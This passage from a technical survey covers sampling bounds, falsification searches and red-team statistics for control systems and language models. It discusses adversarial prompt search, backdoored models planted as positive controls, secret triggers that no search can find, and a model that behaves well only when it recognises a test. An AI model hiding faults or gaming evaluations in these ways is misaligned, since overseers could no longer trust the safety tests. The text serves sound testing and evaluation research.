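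The scenario approach, a method from optimisation, extends the idea to other shapes. A tester chooses a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and finds the smallest one that contains all the sampled endpoints. Theorems bound the probability that a new run ends outside it. A survey by Liu and colleagues reports that researchers have extended the approach to nonconvex shapes, but that the guarantees still generally concern probability, not distance.

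### Distance to the convex hull

The earliest distance guarantees for sampled runs concern the convex hull. Lew and Pavone's theorem, described earlier, states that the hull of the samples converges to the hull of the reachable set. The proof relies on the hull never shrinking as runs are added. Because endpoints depend continuously on starts and inputs, each open region that touches the reachable set has positive probability, so the runs eventually hit it. The theorem doesn't give the number of runs needed, which could be a billion.

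In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2022) add a margin $\varepsilon$ around the hull of the samples and bound the error of this enlarged hull after finitely many runs. They found the method more accurate and much faster than earlier ones on a task that involved verifying a neural network. They also used their analysis to design a controller, which they tested on hardware.

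But even a perfect estimate of the hull can be far from the reachable set. In the earlier ring example, the hull includes the origin, which is one unit from the nearest reachable point. The tester needs a different theorem for distance coverage of the reachable set itself.

### The price of distance coverage

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proved such a theorem for systems without inputs, where the starting state alone determines the run. The tester draws $N$ independent starting states and keeps only the endpoints of the resulting runs. The aim is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reachable endpoint lies within distance $r$ of a sampled one.

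The theorem has three conditions:

- The starting set has no thin points. Every start lies in some ball of a fixed radius that fits inside the set.
- Two runs that start close together separate by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$ by time $T$. The number $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how much the speed can differ between nearby states.
- The sampling density is nowhere below $\rho$ times the uniform density. Uniform sampling has $\rho = 1$.

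Let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The proof covers the reachable set with small balls and considers how many runs it takes to hit every ball.

1. Cover the reachable set with $M$ balls of radius $r/2$, each centred on a reachable point.
2. Every start within $e^{-LT}r/2$ of the one that leads to a ball's centre must also end in that ball.
3. At least $2^{-d}$ of the volume around that start lies inside the starting set, even at the boundary. A run therefore lands in the ball with probability at least $q = \rho\,(e^{-LT}r/4R)^d$.
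4. All $N$ runs miss a given ball with probability at most $(1-q)^N \le e^{-qN}$, so they miss at least one of the $M$ balls with probability at most $Me^{-qN}$.
5. If the runs hit every ball, each reachable point is within $r/2$ of some centre, and that centre is within $r/2$ of a sampled endpoint.

Setting $Me^{-qN} \le \delta$ and inserting a bound on $M$ gives the number of runs that always suffices:

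$$N \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{4e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{d}\left[d\ln\frac{8e^{LT}R}{r} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

The exponent $d$ makes the required number of runs large. Halving $r$ multiplies the leading factor by $2^d$, which is 4 in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Increasing $LT$ from 1 to 2 multiplies it by $e^d$, or about 7 in two dimensions and 163,000 in twelve. If the sampling law gives some region only a tenth of its fair share, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the tester needs ten times as many runs. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra runs, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

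Stretching increases the number of runs needed even in one dimension, as in the system $x' = x^2$ from earlier sections. By $T = 0.32$, small gaps between starts near 1 have grown by a factor of about 2, and gaps near 3 by a factor of about 625. With starts drawn uniformly from $[1,3]$, 15 runs give a 95% chance of an endpoint within 1 of the lowest reachable value. The tester needs about 3,700 runs for the same chance of an endpoint within 1 of the highest.

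### A limit on every method

A cleverer way of using the same endpoints could perhaps need fewer runs. Liu and colleagues prove that this can help only so much. Suppose the tester has fewer than

$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{2r}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

independent endpoints. Then for every method of estimating the reachable set, there is a system in the class for which the estimate is off by more than $r$ with probability greater than $\delta$. The theorem requires $r$ to be small enough relative to the starting set and its smallest allowed features.

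The proof uses two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than $2r$, but only in a region that runs rarely hit. If no run lands in that region, the two systems produce identical data, and any method must give the same answer for both. That answer can't be within $r$ of both sets, so the method fails on at least one of them.

The table uses $LT = 1$, $R/r = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and uniform sampling. The second column gives the number of runs for a box that misses at most 1% of the probability, for comparison.

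| Dimension | Box, 1% of probability | Distance: fewer can fail | Distance: always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,753 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 6 | 6,577 | 7.3 million | $5.8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 12 | 14,818 | $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

Describing a drone's position, orientation and their rates of change already takes twelve numbers. A computer that simulated a million runs per second would take about a year and a half to reach the lower figure for twelve dimensions, compared with a fraction of a second for the box.

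The last two columns differ greatly, by a factor of 4 trillion in twelve dimensions. Liu and colleagues describe their bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of how the bounds depend on $r$, $R$ and $LT$, but the constants also grow with dimension. The theorems show that the number of runs needed grows exponentially, but they don't give a usable estimate of that number.

The lower bound describes the worst system in a class, so a particular system may need far fewer runs. It applies to testers who see only independent endpoints, and doesn't cover those who choose new starts based on earlier results or who know more about the system. For example, a tester who knows the starting set and knows that the dynamics have the linear form $x' = Ax$ needs only twelve runs in twelve dimensions, because the endpoints from twelve linearly independent starts determine the endpoint from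 every other start. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that receive inputs during the run, such as a conversation in which the user keeps sending messages.

### Corners, contraction and uneven sampling

Many real starting sets have corners. If an engineer gives a range for each variable, the starting set is a box, and no ball inside the box can reach its corners. The July theorem excludes such sets. In their October follow-up, Liu and colleagues replace the condition on thin points with a number $\kappa$. For small balls centered on points in the starting set, $\kappa$ is the smallest share of a ball that lies inside the set. This share is 1/4 at the corner of a square and 1/24 at the tip of a 15-degree wedge. They also replace $L$ with a constant $\mu$ that can be negative. The distance between two runs changes by a factor of at most $e^{\mu T}$, so the runs get closer together if $\mu$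 is negative.

With these changes, the number of runs that suffices is

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{2e^{\mu T}R}{r}\right)^{d}\left[\ln\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{4e^{\mu T}R}{r}\right)^{d}\right) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right],$$

and any method can fail with fewer than

$$N = \frac{1}{2\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\mu T}R}{2r}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

The lower bound holds for $d \ge 2$ when both $\kappa$ and $r$ are small enough. For sets with corners like those of a twelve-dimensional box, where $\kappa = 2^{-12}$, it raises the lower figure in the table from $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{17}$. The upper figure stays the same, so a smaller gap remains.

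In two dimensions, the experiments agree well with the theory. Liu and colleagues compared a disc, a square, several triangles and a cusp (a tip that narrows faster than any corner). Halving the error took a little over four times as many runs for the shapes without a cusp, and almost eight times as many for the cusp. A sharp corner multiplies the number of runs needed by a constant factor, whereas a cusp changes how fast the error falls as runs are added.

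Contraction can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In one experiment, every run spiralled towards the origin, with $\mu = -1$ and $L \approx 4.1$. By $T = 2$, the error had fallen to 13% of its initial value, whereas any bound based on $L$ allows it to grow about 3,800-fold. The number of runs needed for an accuracy of 0.03 in 95% of trials fell from about 30,000 at $T = 0$ to about 100 at $T = 2.75$.

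This benefit can stop if the starting set is in separate pieces. When the runs started from nine small squares far apart, the required number stayed at 45 from $T = 3.25$ to $T = 5$. By then, each square had shrunk so much that one run covered it, but that run still didn't cover the neighbouring squares, so random sampling had to start at least one run in each of the nine. A single larger square needed only one run from $T = 4.33$ onwards.

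The July paper also shows how much the sampling law matters. Liu and colleagues drew starting points from the same disc under three laws, one uniform and two that became sparser towards the edge, though each could produce a point in any part of the disc. After a million runs, a method that fits a polynomial boundary around the endpoints had average errors of 0.007 for the uniform law and 0.06 and 0.18 for the others. Under the law that became sparse fastest, increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million reduced the error only from 0.43 to 0.18. Random test generators often favour typical cases, so their samples can be just as sparse at the extremes, where many violations occur.

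### Robot arms with more joints

Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four links to see how dimension affects a more realistic system. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the states have four, six and eight dimensions. The arms moved for one second from slightly uncertain starting positions, under a deliberately weak controller. They measured error as the largest distance from any of 2,000 reference endpoints to the convex hull of the sampled endpoints.

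They fitted a power law to the error for up to 3,000 runs. The table shows how many times more runs a tester needs to halve the error, calculated from the fitted slopes. In the third column, half the runs are versions of the other half that the program has modified to push them towards the edge of the set.

| Dimension | Independent runs | Half the runs pushed outwards | Worst-case theory |
|---|---|---|---|
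| 4 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 64 |
| 8 | 25 | 19 | 256 |

The arms' reachable sets take far fewer runs to cover than the worst case, but the number still rises with every added link. With 3,000 runs, pushing them outwards reduced the error by 59% in four dimensions but only 13% in eight. With 2 to 100 runs, it made the error slightly worse because it left fewer runs to explore the rest of the set.

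These factors depend on details of the experiment. In the July version, which rounded off the corners of the starting set, the slopes for independent runs correspond to factors of 12, 27 and 65. Extrapolating from either set of figures to plan tests of a larger arm would be risky, since a fit to three dimensions and a few thousand runs may not hold beyond them.

### Covering the likely outputs of a language model

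For text, it is unclear what distance should mean. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring one feature of the output and dividing that feature's possible values into $K$ bins. For example, a formality score between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs and a threshold $p$, and the guarantee covers every bin that a run hits with probability at least $p$.

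The proof takes two lines. $N$ independent runs all miss a given bin of this kind with probability at most $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of missing at least one is at most $K(1-p)^N$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/K)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $K = 1$, this is the previous section's bound for a clean result. Cheng and colleagues also require at least as many runs as bins.

For ten bins with $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the tester needs 104 runs. For two bins, safe and unsafe, the tester needs 72 runs at the same settings. If none of them hits the unsafe bin, the tester has 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. That could still mean nearly 50,000 violations in a million uses. Lowering $p$ to one in a million raises the requirement to 3.7 million runs.

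The guarantee requires few runs because it doesn't cover rare outputs. Even if the tester divides the outputs into a million bins, at most 20 of them can each have a probability of 5% or more, and the guarantee only has to cover those. The tester therefore doesn't need one run per bin, and 117 runs are enough.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They used 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution of formality scores, then repeated the estimate 200 times. With 104 runs, the estimates covered every sufficiently likely bin at least as often as the theorem guarantees. About 40 runs would have been enough in this case.

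The paper's worked example on toxicity scores uses too few samples. For eight bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%.

In the main formality experiment, an automated user asked three small models for stories with a formality chosen at random between 0% and 100%. If a story missed the target, the user told the model the story's score and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. In one version, the opening request also included five example texts with their formality levels. Cheng and colleagues repeated this after many different conversation openings and looked for the formality levels a model could reach from at least 90% of the openings.

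Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range within five turns only when given the examples, and SmolLM3-3B didn't reach it with or without them. The feedback didn't always help. When the user asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72% and then stayed between 99.62% and 99.64% over the next four attempts.

### "Certified not reachable"

Amo Alonso and Pavone present the same method in *Controllable AI* and draw a much stronger conclusion. Their figure for Gemma3-4B without examples marks the uncovered formality values as certified not reachable. They write that "no admissible sequence of interventions can push this model's output there". Later, they contrast benchmarks with such certificates, which they describe as independent of any particular prompt distribution. The earlier paper, which Amo Alonso also co-wrote, uses similar wording right after the theorem, where it calls a target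 outside the estimate unreachable with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The theorem doesn't support this, because it covers only bins with probability at least $p$, which is 5% here. If one request in a thousand leads to some formality value, 104 runs have a 90% chance of missing it. The value would then count as unreachable even though a user could reach it by sending the right request.

Cheng and colleagues' own experiment is a counterexample. In the same number of turns, Gemma3-4B could reach the full range with the five examples but not without them. A user who can type anything can also type those examples. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "Guarantees do not transfer to new choices of these variables", meaning the input distribution, the scoring rule and the distribution of openings.

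The published algorithm can also miss values that are reachable from most openings. It keeps only the values reached from every opening in its sample, which contains at least 57 openings under the paper's settings. Suppose a value is reachable from exactly 90% of all openings, which is enough to count as controllable under the paper's definition. The chance that all 57 sampled openings reach it is about 1 in 400, so the algorithm will almost always leave it out. This contradicts a footnote in the paper that rules out such omissions. The theorem for this step limits only how many values the algorithm wrongly includes.

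A narrower version of the claim is defensible. If "admissible" means only the requests that the experiment's template can generate, then examples are not allowed, and the result describes what those requests usually achieve from a given opening, with exceptions among up to 5% of them. The template appears to state percentages to two decimals, which would give about 10,000 possible requests per opening. In the main experiments, the models always picked the most likely token, so a tester could run each request once and find exactly which values the template can reach.

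The claim of independence from the prompt distribution is correct in the sense that the formula for $N$ works for any distribution, even if the tester doesn't know its shape. But each guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the runs, so if the tester samples only English prompts, the theorem gives no information about Portuguese ones.

Cheng and colleagues designed the method to test whether users can steer a model, and a 5% threshold makes sense for that. If fewer than one request in twenty produces the desired formality, the control is not much use. In a safety test, however, the rare outputs are the ones that matter, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it.

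Amo Alonso and Pavone propose certificates as a tool for regulators, and an accurately worded one could be useful. It would specify the input distribution, the threshold and the scorer. For one opening in the formality test, it could read: "For requests drawn from this distribution, we have 95% confidence that every range of scores we did not observe has a probability below 5%."

### Estimating what the runs have not shown

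The binning method guarantees that a tester has seen all the common outputs. The Good-Turing estimate instead approximates the total probability of the outputs the tester has never seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The tester sorts the results of $N$ independent runs into kinds and counts how many kinds appeared exactly once. If this number is $f_1$, the estimated probability that the next run will show a new kind is

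$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

To see why this works, suppose kind $i$ has probability $q_i$. It appears exactly once in $N$ runs with probability $Nq_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this over all kinds and dividing by $N$ gives the expected value of the estimate:

$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}.$$

Each term is the probability of kind $i$ multiplied by the chance that $N-1$ runs all miss it. The sum is therefore the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after $N-1$ runs. This expected probability is slightly lower after $N$ runs, so the estimate is on average a little too high.

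Suppose a red team holds 1,000 independent conversations with a model and records 40 violations of 12 kinds, six of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of violation is $6/1{,}000$, or 0.6%. If the developer then repaired all 12 known faults without introducing others, the model would still misbehave in about 0.6% of conversations, compared with 4% before. The estimate is rough because it depends on a count of only six. Treating that count as a Poisson variable gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%.

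Software testers use this estimate in fuzzing, where a program feeds large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to another program to try to make it crash. The kinds can be the paths that inputs take through the code. If a million independent inputs include 20 whose paths no other input took, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 50,000, and the tester can use that to decide whether to continue. But many fuzzers create new inputs by altering those that found something interesting, so their inputs aren't independent and the estimate can be wrong. The same applies to a red team that builds each attack on the last one.

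The Good-Turing estimate can measure the total probability of unseen behaviour with too few runs for binning to cover it. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of violation, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The binning formula requires about 760,000 runs to see all of them with 95% confidence. After 10,000 runs, the tester will have seen only about 10 kinds, nearly all of them once. The Good-Turing estimate will then be about 0.09%, which matches the combined probability of the other 90.

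The result depends on how the tester sorts the runs. If every distinct transcript counts as its own kind, almost all kinds appear once, and the estimate will be close to 100% for any chatbot. If the only kinds are safe and unsafe, a clean test gives an estimate of zero, although after 1,000 clean runs the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A red team should therefore fix its categories before it reads the transcripts. The estimate also treats all unseen kinds alike, whether they are minor rudeness or instructions for a weapon.

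## Searching for violations and reading a failed search

Falsification is an automated search for a run that violates a specification. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next initial state and inputs, whereas random sampling ignores those results and mostly revisits typical behaviour. The runs from falsification still give an inner approximation of the reachable set, but one that extends towards the unsafe set.

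This can save many runs on the system $x' = x^2$, with its limit of 70 and horizon of 0.32. Suppose a search starts at 2 and moves each new start half the remaining distance towards 3, as long as the endpoint keeps rising. Its eighth run starts at about 2.992 and ends at 70.4, which is a violation. Random sampling from $[1, 3]$ takes 234 runs on average to find one.

### Turning a requirement into a score

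A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little guidance, because a parked car and a car that just stays under the speed limit both pass. Corso and colleagues describe the usual alternative, a number called robustness. It is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if the run violates it, and close to zero if the result was close. Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. A program can then compute the robustness with a few rules:

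1. "The speed is at most 120" scores 120 minus the speed.
2. "A and B" gets the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
3. "Not A" reverses the sign.
4. "Always A" gets the lowest score that A has at any moment, and "eventually A" the highest.

In one of Corso and colleagues' examples, two aircraft must not be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. By these rules, a moment with horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$ scores the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. Aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically score 30. If the vertical distance shrinks to 90 feet, the score falls to −10, which is a violation. The encounter's score is its lowest score at any moment.

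*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a driving case. A simulated car starts at rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings at even intervals over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. With no braking, full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at about 119.6 within the 20 seconds, scoring 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, scoring −0.21. Even full throttle breaks the limit only narrowly, so ten settings chosen at random will almost never break it.

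The score can also mislead a search when a requirement combines quantities of very different sizes. Another requirement for the same car says that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8. A violation needs a fast car and a slow engine, and the score is

$$\max(\text{peak engine speed} - 3{,}000,\; 50 - \text{peak car speed}).$$

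If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 45, the score is 400. Raising the car's speed to 49 leaves the score at 400, even though the car is now closer to a violation, so the score doesn't guide the search toward such changes. ForeSee, one of the programs in the annual falsification competition, avoids this by choosing which part of the formula to score at each stage.

### Minimising the score

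The search now looks for a starting state and inputs that give the lowest score, and it can stop as soon as it finds a negative one. Corso and colleagues group the methods partly by what they need from the simulator.

Black-box optimisers need only the final score of each run. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a random change to the inputs and runs the system again. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ controls how readily it accepts a worse result. Accepting some worse results lets it escape a local minimum that contains no violation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next inputs, which suits slow simulations. These methods search over complete input sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially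 with the horizon.

Tree searches build runs piece by piece and reuse the pieces. A rapidly exploring random tree repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Choose an input that should move the system from there towards the target.
4. Simulate the input for a short time and add the resulting state to the tree.

The system has reached every state in the tree, so the tree is a growing inner approximation of the reachable set. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, either directly or by replaying the inputs that led there. It can also waste effort on targets the system can't reach.

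Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses the next input from the current state. It can handle long horizons and random behavior, but it may need many simulations, and the training can be fragile. CRLFal, a new program in the 2026 competition, uses reinforcement learning and rewards the policy after each piece of input according to how much that piece contributed to a violation, instead of waiting until the end of the run.

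### Search compared with random sampling

The 2026 competition gave most programs ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each, though CRLFal used at most 100. The table shows results from Khandait and colleagues for the simulated car when its inputs had a fixed format. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs based on the requirement, the signal names and earlier scores. The averages include only successful trials.

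| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 31 simulations | 10 of 10, after 1 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 of 10, after 19 | 10 of 10, after 21 | 10 of 10, after 1 |
| No shift out of fourth gear within 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10, after 48 | 10 of 10, after 23 | 10 of 10, after 161 |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 | 10 of 10, after 472 | 10 of 10, after 53 | 9 of 10, after 317 |

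In the first row, 15,000 runs with random inputs produced no violation. By the rule of three, the violation rate under random inputs is then below one in 5,000. This is compatible with CRLFal finding a violation after 31 simulations, because CRLFal searches for any input that breaks the limit, while random sampling measures how often random inputs break it. For the same reason, CRLFal's result doesn't mean that one drive in 31 breaks the limit. Estimating that rate from a directed search requires importance sampling, which corrects for the search oversampling inputs that are likely to break the limit.

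GLLMPro succeeded immediately on the speed limit because a language model can infer from the names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle will make the car go fast, while an ordinary optimiser receives only unnamed numbers. The names are less useful for the gear rule, on which GLLMPro needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give their language model more information, including the outputs of earlier runs and the moment that determined each score. On the benchmarks from the 2025 competition, their program needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements.

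A search can fail even when engineers know where to look. ATheNA, another competitor, lets engineers add hints to the score. For the speed limit, its team added hints favouring high throttle and low braking, which is the right idea, but ATheNA still found no violation in any of the ten trials.

### Searching for prompts

Researchers can search for prompts in the same way. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested which tokens a model can be made to produce, using the probability of the target token as the score. For prompts of up to three tokens, their program tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most likely, and then did the same for the position before it.

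For longer prompts, the search used greedy coordinate gradient. This method starts with random tokens and uses the model's gradients to shortlist 128 replacements for each position. The gradients estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. The method then tests 768 random swaps from the shortlists, keeps the best, and repeats these steps 34 times. This tests about 26,000 prompts of a given length, whereas Falcon-7b has about $10^{48}$ possible prompts of ten tokens.

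This tiny sample was enough to establish the earlier lower bounds of more than 97% for the true next token of a Wikipedia passage and at least 85% for the model's 75 most likely next tokens.

The search did much worse on 616 targets that Bhargava and colleagues drew uniformly from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary, reaching only 46% of them. Its failure to reach the rest does not prove that they are unreachable, though the paper calls them that. In the Wikipedia experiments, the share of missed targets fell roughly exponentially as the prompts grew longer, so some of the vocabulary targets it missed may need prompts longer than ten tokens. Others may have a short prompt that the search overlooked.

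More recent experiments measure whole replies and agents' actions. Cheng and colleagues drew the requests for their formality tests at random, so an optimised search might reach more. Asif and colleagues' tests of agents come closer to a directed search because the simulated user could adapt to each reply.

### Why a failed search gives no bound

The rule of three doesn't apply to a directed search, because each run depends on the earlier ones and the search may keep returning to the same place.

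Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and every value from 0.90 to 0.91 causes a violation. The score has one dip at 0.2, where it stays positive, and a deeper one at 0.905, with a peak between them at 0.8. A hill-climbing search, which takes small steps and accepts only improvements, ends up at 0.2 from any start below 0.8. With a random start, it has an 80% chance of missing the violation, whether it makes a thousand runs or a million. Applying the rule of three to a thousand of these runs would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate, although the true rate under random inputs is 1%. A thousand runs with random inputs would miss the violation only about once in 23,000 tests.

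Restarting the search from new random points helps. Ten independent restarts have only an 11% chance of all ending at 0.2. But if all ten fail, the rule of three's exact formula shows only that the next restart has at most a 26% chance of success. That bound describes this search method, not how many inputs cause violations.

Sometimes the score can't guide the search towards a violation. If a model leaks a file only after a user types a secret six-digit code, and treats every wrong code the same, a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong one. A search that tries 1,000 different codes has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the right one, whichever optimiser it uses. A pass-or-fail scorer creates the same problem even when the system behaves differently near a violation, because it scores near misses the same as clear passes. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier are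 an extreme case, because no efficient search can find their triggers.

Some programs try to supply the missing bound with a statistical model. Part-X, from the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, divides the input space into regions, models the score in each, and estimates what share of all inputs cause a violation. In one test with a line of five cars, the last two must regularly stay at least a certain distance apart for five seconds. Part-X found no violation of this requirement and reported a 95% upper limit of zero on the share of violating inputs. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten trials.

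Another requirement forbids the simulated car from leaving second gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. Part-X again reported an upper limit of zero on the share of inputs that violate the requirement, even though it found a violation in each of ten trials. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests a true share of around 1%. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse Part-X's bounds in depth. At least in these cases, the limits don't work as guarantees, because they depend on how well the model predicts the score between the sampled runs.

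Corso and colleagues describe another stopping rule, which ends a tree search when further runs barely increase how much of the state space it has covered. The tree may stop growing because it has filled the reachable set or because it hasn't found a narrow passage that is the only way into the rest of the set, and the measured growth is the same in both cases.

### Testing the search on known violations

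A tester can learn how much evidence of safety a failed search provides by running the same search on systems known to contain violations. Kaur calls such a system a positive control. For a language model, the control might be a version that the developer deliberately trained to leak customer data under certain conditions. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

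The search must have the same budget on the controls as in the real test. In the 2026 competition, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser found violations of the car's speed limit in five of ten trials, after 1,132 simulations on average. With a cap of 500 simulations, it would have missed most of them.

A search that finds violations in unsafe systems may also report them in systems the tester considers safe, so the tester needs two rates. Let $q_1$ be the detection rate, the probability that one campaign reports a violation in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the alarm rate, the probability that it reports one in a safe system. A campaign fails with probability $1-q_1$ on an unsafe system and $1-q_0$ on a safe one. A failed campaign therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by

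$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}.$$

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. One failed campaign gives $\log_2\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$ bits, and bits from independent campaigns add. All the rates in this table are invented. The second and fourth rows are Kaur's earlier examples.

| Detection rate | Alarm rate | Odds of safety multiplied by | Bits per failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
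| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90 | 6.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe models, and another succeeds against 50% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe models. A failure of the second attack is stronger evidence of safety, even though the first succeeds against more unsafe models. Five independent failures of the first attack give only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the attack in the second row of the table.

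Whether an alarm rate of 0.85 means the scorer is bad depends on the definition of "safe". If "safe" means that violations are impossible, every alarm on a safe system is an error, and replaying the runs should remove most of them. But a strong attack may find a real violation in almost every safe model if "safe" only means that violations are acceptably rare, so the tester has to define the term before measuring the alarm rate.

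Each campaign still counts as one trial, however many linked probes it contains. With the rates in the second row, counting a hundred probes as separate trials would raise the total from 3.17 bits to 317, which is more certainty than any test could justify.

Testers also need enough controls. If a campaign finds the violation in 18 of 20 unsafe systems, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is only 72%. With a detection rate of 72% and an alarm rate of 10%, a failed campaign multiplies the odds of safety by about 3 instead of 9. The alarm rate is harder to measure because the tester needs systems already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on the alarm rate when a direct estimate isn't possible, since this can only understate the evidence.

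### Misses that repeat

Adding up the bits from several campaigns assumes that each has an independent chance of finding the violation. The competition results show that this assumption can fail badly. ARIsTEO, one of the competing programs, builds a fast approximation of the system, searches the approximation for violations, and checks any it finds on the original system. With a free choice of input format, it searched for violations of ten requirements for the simulated car, all of which other methods violated. ARIsTEO found a violation in all ten trials for five of the requirements and in none of the ten trials for the other five.

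Its overall detection rate was therefore 50%. If its failures were independent, ten in a row on a requirement that can be violated would happen about once in 1,000 times, but this happened for half of the requirements. So ten ARIsTEO failures on a similar requirement provide roughly one bit of evidence, rather than the ten bits that independent failures would provide. Random sampling found violations in every trial for three of the five requirements on which ARIsTEO always failed.

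Red teams can have the same problem. Starting each campaign afresh, as Kaur recommends, prevents one from directly influencing the next, but two experts who learned the same techniques may still overlook the same fault. Running several campaigns on each control shows how often they all miss a fault, which is less likely when they use different methods. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared its own program, DTFal, with tools from the 2024 competition. One of these, FReaK, needed very few simulations on most problems but failed on an aircraft and a fuel controller. DTFal, which uses decision trees to choose where to look, found violations in both.

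### Planted violations and real ones

The detection rate on controls applies to a real system only if the system's violations are about as hard to find as those in the controls. The competition's known violations are biased toward ones that are easier to find, because someone had to find each of them first. For example, none of the programs that tried in 2026 found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser. There may be none, or all of the programs may have missed it. Leaving such cases out of the controls makes the programs look more reliable than they are.

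Building artificial systems is one way to get controls that don't depend on earlier searches. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced five such systems in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. The program FalBenchGen generated them by training models on behaviour that fits a chosen formula. In 2026, none of the programs with reported results found a violation of the second system's requirement. These failures count as misses only if someone has confirmed that the trained model contains a violation.

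Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A developer who trains a model to leak data when a user claims to be an administrator will probably plant a fault that a red team would think to look for. Suppose a campaign detects 90% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A failed campaign then gives 0.36 bits of evidence against a real fault, instead of the 3.17 bits calculated from the detection rate for planted faults. The bias can also run the other way, since a planted fault with a secret trigger may be harder to find than any accidental fault.

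Testers can reduce the bias by having people outside the red team plant several kinds of fault, and by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind. They can also run the search on an old version in which users found real faults after release, without telling the red team what those faults were. Neither method helps if the model under test recognises the campaign and behaves well during it while the control doesn't. Kaur notes that the detection rate measured on the control would then overstate how often the search finds faults in the model under test.

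## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

If 1,000 runs produce no violations, the violation rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the test can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million. Over a million uses, the first rate would produce about 100 violations and the second probably none. A tester who can't do millions of runs can instead sample from a distribution in which violations are common and correct the estimate for the change, or measure how close ordinary runs come to a violation and extrapolate. Both methods require an assumption about the violations that the test didn't find.

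### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of run $x$ under the sampling law the tester cares about, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the run is a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is $p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$. The tester chooses a second distribution $Q$, the proposal, under which violations are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ gives

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x).$$

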